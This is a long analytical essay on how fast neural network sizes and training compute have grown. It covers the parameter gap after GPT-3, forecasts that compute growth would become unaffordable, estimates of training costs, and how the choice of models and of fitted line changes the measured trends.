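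The other is that "no trend" in the upper group means that the trend could not be determined. The group's 27 models all date from about two years, and the range for their growth runs from −0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year. The largest models could have been shrinking by 60% a year or growing by as much as 58%, more than twice the rate for the whole period before 2018. The language models show a slight decline, but it disappears without Switch and GShard, two early mixture-of-experts models that were unusually large for their date.

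### GPT-3 and the parameter gap

The upper cluster began with GPT-3. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, and three months later GPT-3 had 175 billion. Tenfold growth would have taken almost 11 years at the pre-2018 rate, and 14 months even with a doubling every 4.2 months.

Villalobos and colleagues call GPT-3 the first language model above the gap, but it was only the first dense one. The sparse network behind Turchin's forecast had 137 billion parameters in January 2017, more than three years before GPT-3. That network was an isolated case, but other companies followed GPT-3 with a series of dense models, including Jurassic-1, Gopher and PaLM.

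Derek Jones had already noticed how few models lay in between and called for an explanation in terms of computing equipment. Villalobos and colleagues first checked whether the gap could be a coincidence. They assumed that the logarithm of model size follows a straight line with random scatter around it:

log(s) = βt + ε

Here s is the size, t the date, β the growth rate and ε a random number from a normal distribution. They estimated the growth rate and the scatter from the real data, then generated 10,000 artificial histories, each with 238 models on the same dates as the real ones. In each history they looked for the widest gap in size with at least ten models on either side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000.

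I would not put much weight on that exact figure, because 10,000 simulated histories are too few to measure such a small probability directly. The simulation also assumes one growth rate from 1952 to 2022, which is inconsistent with the fitted lines. The result shows that a single trend with random scatter describes the data badly, but the gap may be only part of the reason. The test does allow for Jones having spotted this gap before anybody tested it, because it uses the widest gap anywhere.

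The evidence is weaker within each field. For the 71 language models alone, 12 of which are above the gap, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is 0.02. For the "other" models alone, it is 0.23, which is quite compatible with chance. So the gap mainly needs explaining among language models.

The gap was also never quite empty. Anthropic had a language model with 52 billion parameters, but it didn't qualify as notable. The dataset left out a 39-billion version of HyperCLOVA, a 62-billion version of PaLM and a 68-billion version of FLAN because it included only the largest model from each paper. Villalobos and colleagues replied that this rule doesn't explain why so few papers had a largest model in that range.

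### Why were there so few models in between?

One possible cause is the difficulty of splitting a model across machines. Training a model takes more memory than storing its parameters, because the training algorithm keeps several extra numbers for each one. A single GPU of the time could hold about 1 to 2 billion parameters during training. A computing node usually contains 8 or 16 GPUs with fast connections between them, so it could hold up to about 20 billion.

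For any larger model, developers had to use slower memory outside the GPUs or spread the model over several nodes. Using several nodes requires a lot of new code, and the connections between nodes are slower than those within one. Once a team has written this code, however, it can reuse it for much larger models.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that training costs $1 million per billion parameters and the engineering needed to use several nodes adds $20 million. A model with 20 billion parameters then costs $20 million, or $1 million per billion. A model with 25 billion costs $45 million, or $1.8 million per billion, and a model with 70 billion costs $90 million, or about $1.3 million per billion. Past the threshold, the cost per parameter falls as the model grows, so a team that can afford to cross it has a reason to go well past it.

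Villalobos and colleagues were confident that this threshold existed, but not that crossing it was expensive enough to cause the gap. The practitioners they wrote to hadn't mentioned it as a major factor. There was a similar threshold for running a finished model, because one GPU could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. But splitting a finished model across GPUs is easier than splitting one in training. Meta released its 175-billion-parameter OPT to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs.

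Villalobos and colleagues thought the best-supported explanation for the gap was competition with GPT-3. After May 2020, anyone who wanted to set a record in generating text had to build a bigger model or find a better method, and most built a bigger model. Teams with other aims did not need to. The models above the gap mostly set records for generating text in English or Chinese, while those below it include models for Arabic, Japanese, computer code and speech recognition, along with experiments in new methods. This comparison is rough, because Villalobos and colleagues only skimmed the papers' abstracts.

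If this explanation were right, a gap would have followed every large jump. They counted about four tenfold jumps among language models, and one of them, Word2Vec (a system from the early 2010s that represents words as lists of numbers), was not followed by a gap. They suggested that 2020 was different because the jump was far more expensive and because scaling laws had convinced people that larger models would perform better.

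I think the selection of models may also have contributed. One way for a model to qualify for the dataset was to set a record. After GPT-3, an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model was unlikely to set one in generating text, so it would probably have been left out unless it was notable for something else. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model is an example. If this is right, the shortage of notable models of that size may have been greater than the shortage of models of that size overall.

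Villalobos and colleagues rejected two other explanations:

- Jones had proposed that around 50 billion parameters it becomes cheaper to use specially built supercomputers than rented hardware. But most models on both sides of the gap were trained on GPUs or on Google's own AI chips, both of which were available to rent.
- Perhaps rich companies built the large models and everyone else built the small ones. This doesn't explain why the rich companies built so few in between, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook also had notable models below the gap.

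### Did the gap close?

The gap in model sizes initially spanned a full order of magnitude, from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters. By 2022, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, had already narrowed it to 0.54 orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues expected the rest to disappear within a couple of years as other fields caught up and people trained models for a wider range of purposes.

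It is hard to tell from later statistics whether it did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the mean size of downloaded open models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, which is at the lower edge of the gap. But the median was only 406 million, so a small share of very large models must account for most of the mean, and there may be few models near 20 billion. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Omdia that includes a fast-growing category of midsized open models. This is suggestive, but "midsized" could refer to many different sizes.

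The question has also become less clear because many large models are now mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, a popular open model, has a trillion total parameters, which puts it far above the gap, but 32 billion active parameters for each token, which puts it inside the gap. To settle the question, someone would have to choose whether to count total or active parameters and repeat the simulation with the notable models released since 2022.

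### Was there an upward bend before 2018?

The fitted trend for the years before 2018 contradicts the idea of explosive growth. Its doubling time of 39 months is more than four times the 9 months that Turchin assumed. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Turchin followed Google's largest networks, while Villalobos and colleagues followed notable models of all sizes. But if the growth of neural networks in general had been accelerating strongly, their data should show it too.

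A mild acceleration is harder to rule out. By the fitted trend, model sizes grew from about 10 parameters in 1952 to 30 million in 2018, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 onwards, as Epoch AI estimated by eye, they grew by 2.7 to 3.6 orders of magnitude in the last 18 years. That leaves 2.9 to 3.8 for the first 48 years, when sizes would have doubled every 46 to 60 months. Growth would then have been two or three times faster after 2000 than before.

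I wouldn't read much into this, because it combines an estimate by eye with a line fitted to a different set of models. There are also few early models. About 80% of the 238 date from after 2010, so fewer than 50 cover the first six decades, and Villalobos and colleagues considered the data reliable only for the last decade. "Steady until 2018" is a fair description of the data, but they may be too sparse to reveal a gentle curve.

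The growth rate clearly rose after 2018. The increase appears whether one fits a single line to the later models or keeps only those below 20 billion parameters, where growth was still about five times faster than before. The trend is exponential with a break, though, and nothing in the fits suggests that growth kept getting faster from year to year. Nobody writing in 2018 could have found this break, because nearly all of the evidence for it came later. Over the next four years, notable models doubled in size about twice as fast as Turchin had assumed.

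Fitting one line across the whole period can easily hide such a break. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a single line to Epoch AI's data on 40 frontier models from 2010 to 2024 and found a doubling every 8.9 months, with an R² of 0.66. I fitted a line to an artificial series of evenly spaced points that doubles every 39.1 months until mid-2018 and every 4.2 months after that. That line also has a doubling time of 8.9 months. The exact match must be partly luck, since the frontier models are a different selection, but it shows that a doubling time of 8.9 months is not evidence against a break.

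The projected date for a typical notable model to reach the size of the brain, taken here as 100 trillion parameters, depends heavily on how growth changed in 2018. Starting from 30 million parameters in the middle of that year, a typical model would reach that size in 2089 at the old rate, in late 2032 at the rate of the models below the gap, and in early 2026 at the rate of all the later models.

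The last of these dates has passed, and the largest model in Li's collection still has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the fastest rate can't have lasted. Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil describes a less abrupt slowdown, with OpenAI's models growing another tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, to 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, before the leading models became smaller.

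## The view that the growth could not be paid for much longer

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 (later writers give 3.4 months). Turchin cited the finding as a sign of acceleration. Other writers also accepted it, but calculated what the growth would cost. Compute was growing about tenfold a year and the price of an operation was falling much more slowly, so the cost of a record-setting experiment was rising nearly as fast as its compute.

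These arguments are about compute, but they also apply to model size. A developer who can't pay for more compute can enlarge a dense language model only by training it on less text, because training compute follows the formula C = 6ND.

### Carey's calculation

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the growth in compute would cost more than anyone could spend. At one doubling every 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run (0.25 OOMs a year), but only every 12 years more recently (0.08 OOMs a year). After subtracting these rates, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey got 1.1 to 1.4 years because his footnotes use 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, where the formula needs 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year.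 This error makes his dates three to ten months too late.

He started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, and put its computing cost at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He set a limit of $20 billion for private companies, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. His limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

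| Who pays | Limit | Years until the limit, by Carey's figures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| The US government, if new hardware makes computing another 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 | Late 2026 to late 2028 |

Carey argued that the trend could continue much longer than that only if the economy itself grew tenfold a year. He called his dates upper bounds because the trend could stop sooner if AI turned out to be less useful than people hoped. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware technology. Carey thought this bold because he estimated that private companies would become unable to pay for it before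 then.

He did think that training runs might match the computation of a human brain over a childhood before the trend ended. His middle estimate for simulating a brain was 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over eighteen years. If the trend had continued, a training run would have used that much by early 2022. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, came close, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison assumes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, and other estimates of the brain's speed were up to ten million times higher.

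### The price of a smaller error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked how much compute it takes to improve performance. They argued that deep learning works well partly because its networks have more parameters than training examples, which makes them very flexible. To keep this advantage, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by examples, so it grows at least as fast as n². Statistical theory adds that the typical error generally falls no faster than 1/√n. Together these give:

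compute ∝ (1 / error)⁴, at best

Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times as many examples. The network then needs 4 times as many parameters, so training takes 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

The argument applies less well to language models. GPT-3 had fewer parameters than training tokens, so its developers weren't enlarging it to keep the number of parameters above the number of tokens. But the fourth-power relationship still follows if developers increase parameters and text in proportion for another reason.

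Thompson and colleagues illustrated how flexibility increases the data and computation a model needs, using a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model with just those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, which here penalised the model for using unnecessary factors, cut this to 175 but saved much less computation.

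They then searched 1,058 papers for the compute and error rates of real systems. On ImageNet, the number of operations needed to run a network once rose with about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% range of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. For other tasks, they had to use a rougher measure of compute, the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time.

| Task and measure | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
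|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | About 200 times |
| ImageNet, operations per run of the network | 9 | About 500 times |
| ImageNet, hardware used in training | 14 | About 16,000 times |
| Detecting objects, finding names in text, translation | About 50 | About 10¹⁵ times |

These exponents come from comparing different systems, so they mix the effect of compute with everything else that varied between papers. Compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Thompson and colleagues added a time trend and found that three years of better algorithms improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

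Thompson and colleagues projected the cost of lowering the error rate on ImageNet, counting only a network's first guess. The best rate was 11.5%. Reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars. They meant these figures to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to spend that much. They concluded that progress along existing lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

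The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the exponent. It matches an exponent of 14, at which the improvement would take about 100,000 times the compute of the best existing system. With an exponent of 9, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the compute and cost around $2 billion.

### The US economy by June 2026

The most detailed forecast was *AI and Compute*, by Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It extended the 3.4-month doubling and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates. A petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, cost about $450. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 of these, which would cost $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed throughout.

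By the end of 2021 the trend line stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. In May 2023 the projected cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would exceed US GDP. Falling compute prices would delay the GDP crossing only to November 2026 if a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, or to May 2027 if it did so every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years.

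Chips would run out too. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that a chip lasted three years. By the end of 2025, training one model on the trend line would occupy every such chip in the world for its whole working life. If the supply were ten times their estimate, this would happen only a year later.

They also described an engineering limit that was perhaps the most immediate, the difficulty of splitting a model across machines. Megatron-Turing trained on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. With more processors, communication between them could delay the whole training run. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors than they were already using.

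Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun. When GPT-3 came out, the trend line implied that the largest model would use 20,000 petaFLOPS-days. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of that, which put it about eight months behind the trend. The developers of Megatron-Turing estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. If they had released one in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

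### What single training runs have cost

Companies rarely publish their training costs, and estimates depend on what they include. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each final training run as its electricity plus the value its hardware lost during the run. They assumed that better chips reduce the value of existing ones by about 28% a year. At that rate, a 100-day run on a new $100 million cluster costs about $9 million plus electricity.

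For GPT-4, released in March 2023, this method gives $40 million, the highest cost they found for any model announced by then. Other ways of counting the cost give up to twenty times as much. The rental figure below comes from Stanford's AI Index, as reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, and the others are from Cottier and colleagues.

| What the estimate for GPT-4 covers | Cost |
|---|---|
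| Final run, lost hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | $79 million |
| Lost hardware value over the whole development, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware for the final run outright | $800 million |

The growth rate depends less on how cost is measured. Across 41 frontier models, the combined cost of hardware depreciation and electricity rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range from 2.0 to 2.9, and rental costs rose 2.5-fold. If this growth continued, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest run to cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The newest update, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), puts growth at 3.5-fold a year.

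Two later runs cost several hundred million dollars each. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges (the square root of the product of each range's low and high figures) gives roughly $390 million. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4 in two ways, from rental prices and from lost hardware value plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both methods use the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which is based on vague statements from xAI, so their agreement doesn't remove much of the uncertainty.

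The record training cost has risen more slowly than 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would have grown to $2.6 billion by July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to that month, puts the record at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. The data cover only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing. Leading companies also didn't always need a record budget. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, no more than GPT-4 had two years earlier.

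### How the predictions turned out

Carey, like Lohn and Musser, calculated these sums to show that the trend had to break. None of them expected anyone to spend that much. The table shows how far actual spending fell below the trend.

| Milestone | Cost | When the trend would reach it | Most expensive run for comparison | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's limit for companies | $20 billion | Spring 2022 to early 2023 | GPT-4, $40 million | 500-fold |
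| Carey's limit for the US government | $200 billion | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4, $40 million | 5,000-fold |
| Lohn and Musser: finding the Higgs boson | $13 billion | May 2023 | GPT-4, $40 million | 330-fold |
| Lohn and Musser: a year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 | GPT-4.5, about $390 million | 1,200-fold |
| Lohn and Musser: US GDP | About $26 trillion | June 2026 | Grok 4, $490 million | 50,000-fold |

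Those who held this view were right that a doubling every 3.4 or 3.5 months couldn't last. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, Carey's starting point, to mid-2023, the end of Brockman's five more years, the largest training run would have used about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4 used around a thousandth of that.

But growth fell below the trend long before spending reached its calculated limits. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017. Two and a half years later, GPT-3 used only about twice as many, when Lohn and Musser's trend line implied about 11 times as many. Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser were therefore probably right that a slowdown had begun, but the spending limits that they and Carey calculated can't explain it. AlphaGo Zero may simply have been unusually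 expensive for its time.

Lohn and Musser's broader expectation, that developers would have to rely less on increasing compute, has not come true so far. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. That is much slower than the old trend of 11- to 12-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years. But compute still grew very fast through the years in which they expected budgets, chips and engineering to hold it back. The supply of chips grew, and GPT-4.5 was probably trained on 9 to 22 times as many GPUs as Megatron-Turing. Their advice that governments should concentrate on attracting talent "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power" rested partly on the expectation of a much sharper slowdown than the one that followed.

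Thompson and colleagues' forecast is harder to score because they gave no date. No known training run has cost anywhere near the $100 billion they projected for ImageNet, so that projection is untested. Their warning that progress would soon become unaffordable was premature, but improvement remained expensive. In an example from CSET, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. Failures fell from 35% to 25%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 7, well above the theoretical minimum of 4. Error can still fall at such exponents while budgets grow quickly. With compute rising fivefold a year, it would halve about every four years even under a ninth-power law.

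The final run is also a poor measure of what a company can afford, because most of the money is spent on other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Carey's $10 million figure for AlphaGo Zero included experiments, so his $20 billion limit should be compared with spending on experiments as well as the final run. OpenAI's $5 billion would have been only a quarter of that limit even if it had all gone into a single project.

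Carey's reasoning still applies to the slower growth, but it gives later dates. A $20 billion final run would cost 41 times as much as Grok 4's. If the record cost rose 3.5-fold a year from July 2025, it would reach $20 billion in mid-2028, close to the latest date in his original forecast. At 2.4-fold a year, it would get there in the autumn of 2029.

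## How the choice of models and of fitted line changes the answer

Estimates of how fast neural networks grew before 2018 range from doubling every 9 months (Turchin) to doubling every 39 months (Villalobos and colleagues). Much of the disagreement comes from choices about which models to count and what shape of line to fit. Turchin drew a line between two of Google's largest networks, while Villalobos and colleagues fitted theirs to 109 notable models going back to 1952.

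### Which models get into the data

Epoch AI's current database has few models from before 2010. *Inclusion*, a guide to the database, lists 215 from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years, as of June 2026. Epoch AI took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Textbooks cover the networks that turned out to matter, and nobody knows whether the forgotten ones were larger or smaller.

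The dataset behind the 39 months has the same weakness, since 80% of its 238 models date from after 2010. Yet Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of only 36 to 41 months for the doubling time before 2018, which looks too narrow. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope is

standard error = slope × √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

With an R² of 0.62 and 109 models, the standard error is 7.6% of the slope, which gives a 95% range of 34 to 46 months. For the models after 2018, the same formula widens the range from 3.5–4.3 months to 3.3–5.7 months. These wider ranges still reflect only the scatter of the points around the line, not the bias in the choice of models.

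That bias can work in either direction. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* considers how a larger sample would change the trend in training compute, and the same reasoning applies to model size. Less-cited papers tend to describe smaller experiments. Adding such papers evenly across all periods would lower the line without changing its slope. But less-cited papers from the past few years are easier to find than those from the 1970s, so the recent end of the line would probably fall further, making growth look slower.

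Other selection rules make growth look faster. Epoch AI now also counts a model as notable if its training cost more than a million dollars. Hardly any early networks cost that much, so the rule mainly adds recent models, and expensive models are usually large. In 2021, Epoch AI also acknowledged favoring papers whose parameter counts were easy to find, especially those that tested how large a model could get.

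### Record-holders and typical models

The largest models can grow faster than typical ones just because researchers publish more models. Suppose the sizes of each year's models scatter around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of ten models will be about 1.54 orders of magnitude above the average, and the largest of a hundred about 2.51. If researchers go from publishing ten models a year to a hundred, the largest becomes about nine times bigger while the typical model stays the same size.

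A single extreme model can also prevent later ones from setting records. The compute data in *Compute Trends* include seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months (the accompanying text gives one year). Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs, there are nine record-setters and the doubling time is 7.5 months. The list gets longer because later models no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute. *Compute Trends* cautions against fitting trends to records because outliers can easily dominate them.

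### Word2Vec and other outliers

Nearly all of Word2Vec's parameters are in its word vectors, so its size depends mostly on the size of its vocabulary. Villalobos and colleagues put its large version, which they date to 2014, at around 10 billion parameters, about 800 times the size of a typical model on their trend line. They treated it as an outlier because it works differently from most other systems. It may still be in their fits, because the 109 models before 2018 and the 129 after add up to all 238 in the dataset.

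Some older language systems raise the same problem. Hiero, a translation system from 2005, was a statistical model whose parameter count also grew with its vocabulary. Hiero and IBM's Watson each raised the size of the largest language model in the dataset roughly tenfold.

An outlier's effect on the growth rate depends on its date as well as its size, as the eight systems below show. The size of Theseus, a robotic mouse that learned its way through a maze, comes from Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Theseus stored its route in relay circuits and wasn't a neural network, but Our World in Data's chart starts with it.

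| System | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | 40 |
| Deep belief network by Raina and colleagues | 2009 | 100 million |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million |
| Google's image network | 2012 | 1 billion |
| Word2Vec (large) | 2014 | About 10 billion |
| Google's dense translation system | 2016 | 278 million |
| Google's sparse language model | 2017 | 137 billion |
| The first GPT | 2018 | 110 million |

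The next table gives doubling times from log-linear fits to these systems, using whole years as dates. The fits are the author's own arithmetic.

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time, 1950 to 2018 | Doubling time, 2009 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 months | 25 months |
| Without Word2Vec | 32 months | 25 months |
| Without the sparse language model | 33 months | Nearly 14 years |
| Without either | 35 months | About 60 years |

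In the right-hand column, leaving out Word2Vec doesn't change the growth rate. Word2Vec falls at the average date of the seven systems since 2009, which is 2014, so removing it lowers the whole line by about a third without tilting it. The sparse model is close to the end of the period, where it tilts the line strongly. Leaving it out changes the result from a doubling in network size about every two years to hardly any growth.

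The doubling times in the left-hand column are fairly close to the published 39 months. Neither outlier changes them much, because Theseus is 59 years older than the next system and largely fixes the slope.

Word2Vec probably matters even less in the full dataset. If the 109 models before 2018 have an average date of about 2004, with a standard deviation of 15 years, including Word2Vec shortens the doubling time by only about half a month. Hiero would be near the middle of that period and have less effect still. But in a fit that started in 2000, Hiero would be near the beginning, so keeping it would flatten the line before 2018 and make the later jump look sharper.

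The choice of models matters much more for the largest language models. If word tables and sparse networks are included, the record rose from 10 billion parameters in 2014 to 137 billion in January 2017, and then to the 10 trillion of *M6-10T* in October 2021. It doubled about every 10 months before 2017 and every 9 months afterwards, with no obvious break in 2018. If only dense networks are included, parameter counts doubled in just under 5 months on average between Google's translation system of 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020. So part of the jump around 2018 was dense language models reaching sizes that other kinds of model already had.

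The early sparse models Switch and GShard date from 2020 and 2021, so keeping or dropping them can't affect the line before 2018.

### One line, a break or a curve

To test for a break in the trend, a statistician fits one line to all the data, then fits again with a slope that can change at some date, and checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. The published fits are enough for a rough version of this test. With standard errors from the formula above, the slopes are 0.092 ± 0.007 OOMs a year before mid-2018 and 0.86 ± 0.11 after. The difference is 6.7 times its standard error.

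If the date is fixed in advance, a difference of about 2 standard errors is enough to reject a constant growth rate at the usual 5% level. The threshold should be higher here because Villalobos and colleagues seem to have picked 2018 after looking at the data, and trying many dates will turn up one where random scatter looks like a break. A simulation like the one for the parameter gap can correct for this by searching each artificial history for its most convincing break. This typically raises the threshold to about 3 standard errors, which the 2018 break still easily exceeds. However, the calculation treats the models as independent, and models from the same company often aren't.

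A constant growth rate is therefore very unlikely for the models in this dataset. But the test would also reject a constant rate if growth had sped up gradually, so choosing between a break and a curve requires comparing the two directly.

A more flexible shape has an unfair advantage in such a comparison, because extra adjustable numbers can only reduce the errors, even when they are fitting noise. With eight points on different dates, a curve with eight adjustable numbers can pass through all of them and still be useless for prediction. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each adjustable number. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

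BIC = n ln(S / n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable numbers in the line. Lower scores are better. With eight models, each extra adjustable number adds ln(8), or about 2.1 points, to the score, so it improves the score only if it reduces the errors enough to more than offset that.

The table applies this to eight dense networks: the five dense networks from 2009 to 2018 in the list above, Turing-NLG and GPT-3 from 2020, and PaLM from 2022. The arithmetic is again the author's own. The smooth curve is a parabola on a logarithmic axis. The break is a change of slope in 2018, and its date counts as an adjustable number.

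| Shape | Adjustable numbers | Sum of squared errors | BIC | Projected size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 trillion |
| Smooth upward curve | 3 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 4,400 trillion |
| Exponential with a break | 4 | 2.0 | −2.6 | 5,600 trillion |

The line with a break scores best, with a doubling every 87 months before 2018 and every 4 months afterwards. It leads the smooth curve by only 2.5 points, which is weak evidence. Another common score, the Akaike criterion with its correction for small samples, penalizes complex fits so heavily at this sample size that the single exponential comes first. Eight models are too few to settle the shape. A proper comparison would fit all three shapes to the full dataset, then repeat the fits without the sparse models and word tables.

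The last column shows that a closer fit to past data does not guarantee a better forecast. The single exponential has the largest errors, but its projection of 0.8 trillion is within a factor of about two of the largest model in Li's 2026 collection, which has 1.6 trillion. The other two projections are more than 2,000 times that size. The single exponential did better partly by luck, because published sizes rose more slowly after 2022 and nothing in the earlier data could have shown that they would.

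### The data to 2026, and the sizes nobody publishes

Our World in Data fits one line to the sizes of notable models since 2010. In January 2025 it reported that sizes doubled about every year. Like the single line through Epoch AI's frontier models, this line could conceal a change in the growth rate. If sizes had followed the two published trends until mid-2022 and then stopped growing, a line through evenly spaced points from 2010 to late 2024 would still have a doubling time of about 11 months.

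The highest parameter count in the data at that time was 1.6 trillion, for QMoE, a compressed version of the 2021 Switch Transformer. But Epoch AI's 2021 collection already included Facebook's recommender, with 12 trillion parameters. A record can't fall, so the difference must come from which systems the data cover or how Epoch AI counts them. The largest model in Li's collection of language models also has 1.6 trillion parameters. If *M6-10T* doesn't count, the known record therefore hasn't risen for about five years.

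The data is still incomplete, even with more models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the current version of the chart, draws on an Epoch AI database. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database has a parameter count for 2,377 of its 3,731 models, or 64%. The models without a count can't appear on a chart of model size.

Companies are more likely to withhold the sizes of their leading commercial models, so the missing sizes can distort the trend more than random gaps would. Suppose typical notable models had 10 billion parameters in 2020. Five years later, companies publish the sizes of six out of ten such models, which have 30 billion parameters each, and withhold the sizes of the other four, which have a trillion each. The average size of all ten on a logarithmic scale is 122 billion, a doubling every 17 months. A chart of only the published sizes would show growth to 30 billion,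 a doubling every 38 months, which is less than half the actual rate.

These numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller or even in the opposite direction. Erdil argued that leading models became smaller for a while after GPT-4, so a model whose size is secret isn't always larger than one whose size is published. Methods such as Li's can estimate some of the missing sizes, but only roughly.

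Some figures on the chart are also very uncertain. Epoch AI labels each model's data "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. One label covers model size, compute and dataset size, and reflects whichever figure is least certain. At one doubling a year, a factor of 30 is nearly five years of growth. The apparent slowdown since 2022 is therefore less certain than the jump around 2018, when developers still routinely published the sizes of their largest models.

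## Whether the growth of training compute sped up or slowed down

Studies of training compute disagree about as much as studies of model size. One found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, another found that growth had nearly stopped, and a third found that compute doubled about every six months. They cover different years and models, which explains most of the disagreement.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

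OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gave the first estimate. They chose 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which is 18 doublings in about five years, or one every 3.3 months. A line fitted to the data gave a doubling time of 3.4 months.

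Carey and Turchin took the figure of 3.5 months from OpenAI's original text. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves that text and the chart's caption, which gave 3.43 months, so the later change to 3.4 looks like a correction of the rounding. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It originally assumed a doubling every 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise over the same years, and now assumes a doubling every two years, which would have produced a sevenfold rise.

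Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could. The image network ResNet needs 11.4 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one picture. Each pair counts as six operations in training, as in the formula C = 6ND. Training went through 1.2 million pictures 128 times. Multiplying these numbers gives about 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.12 petaFLOPS-days.

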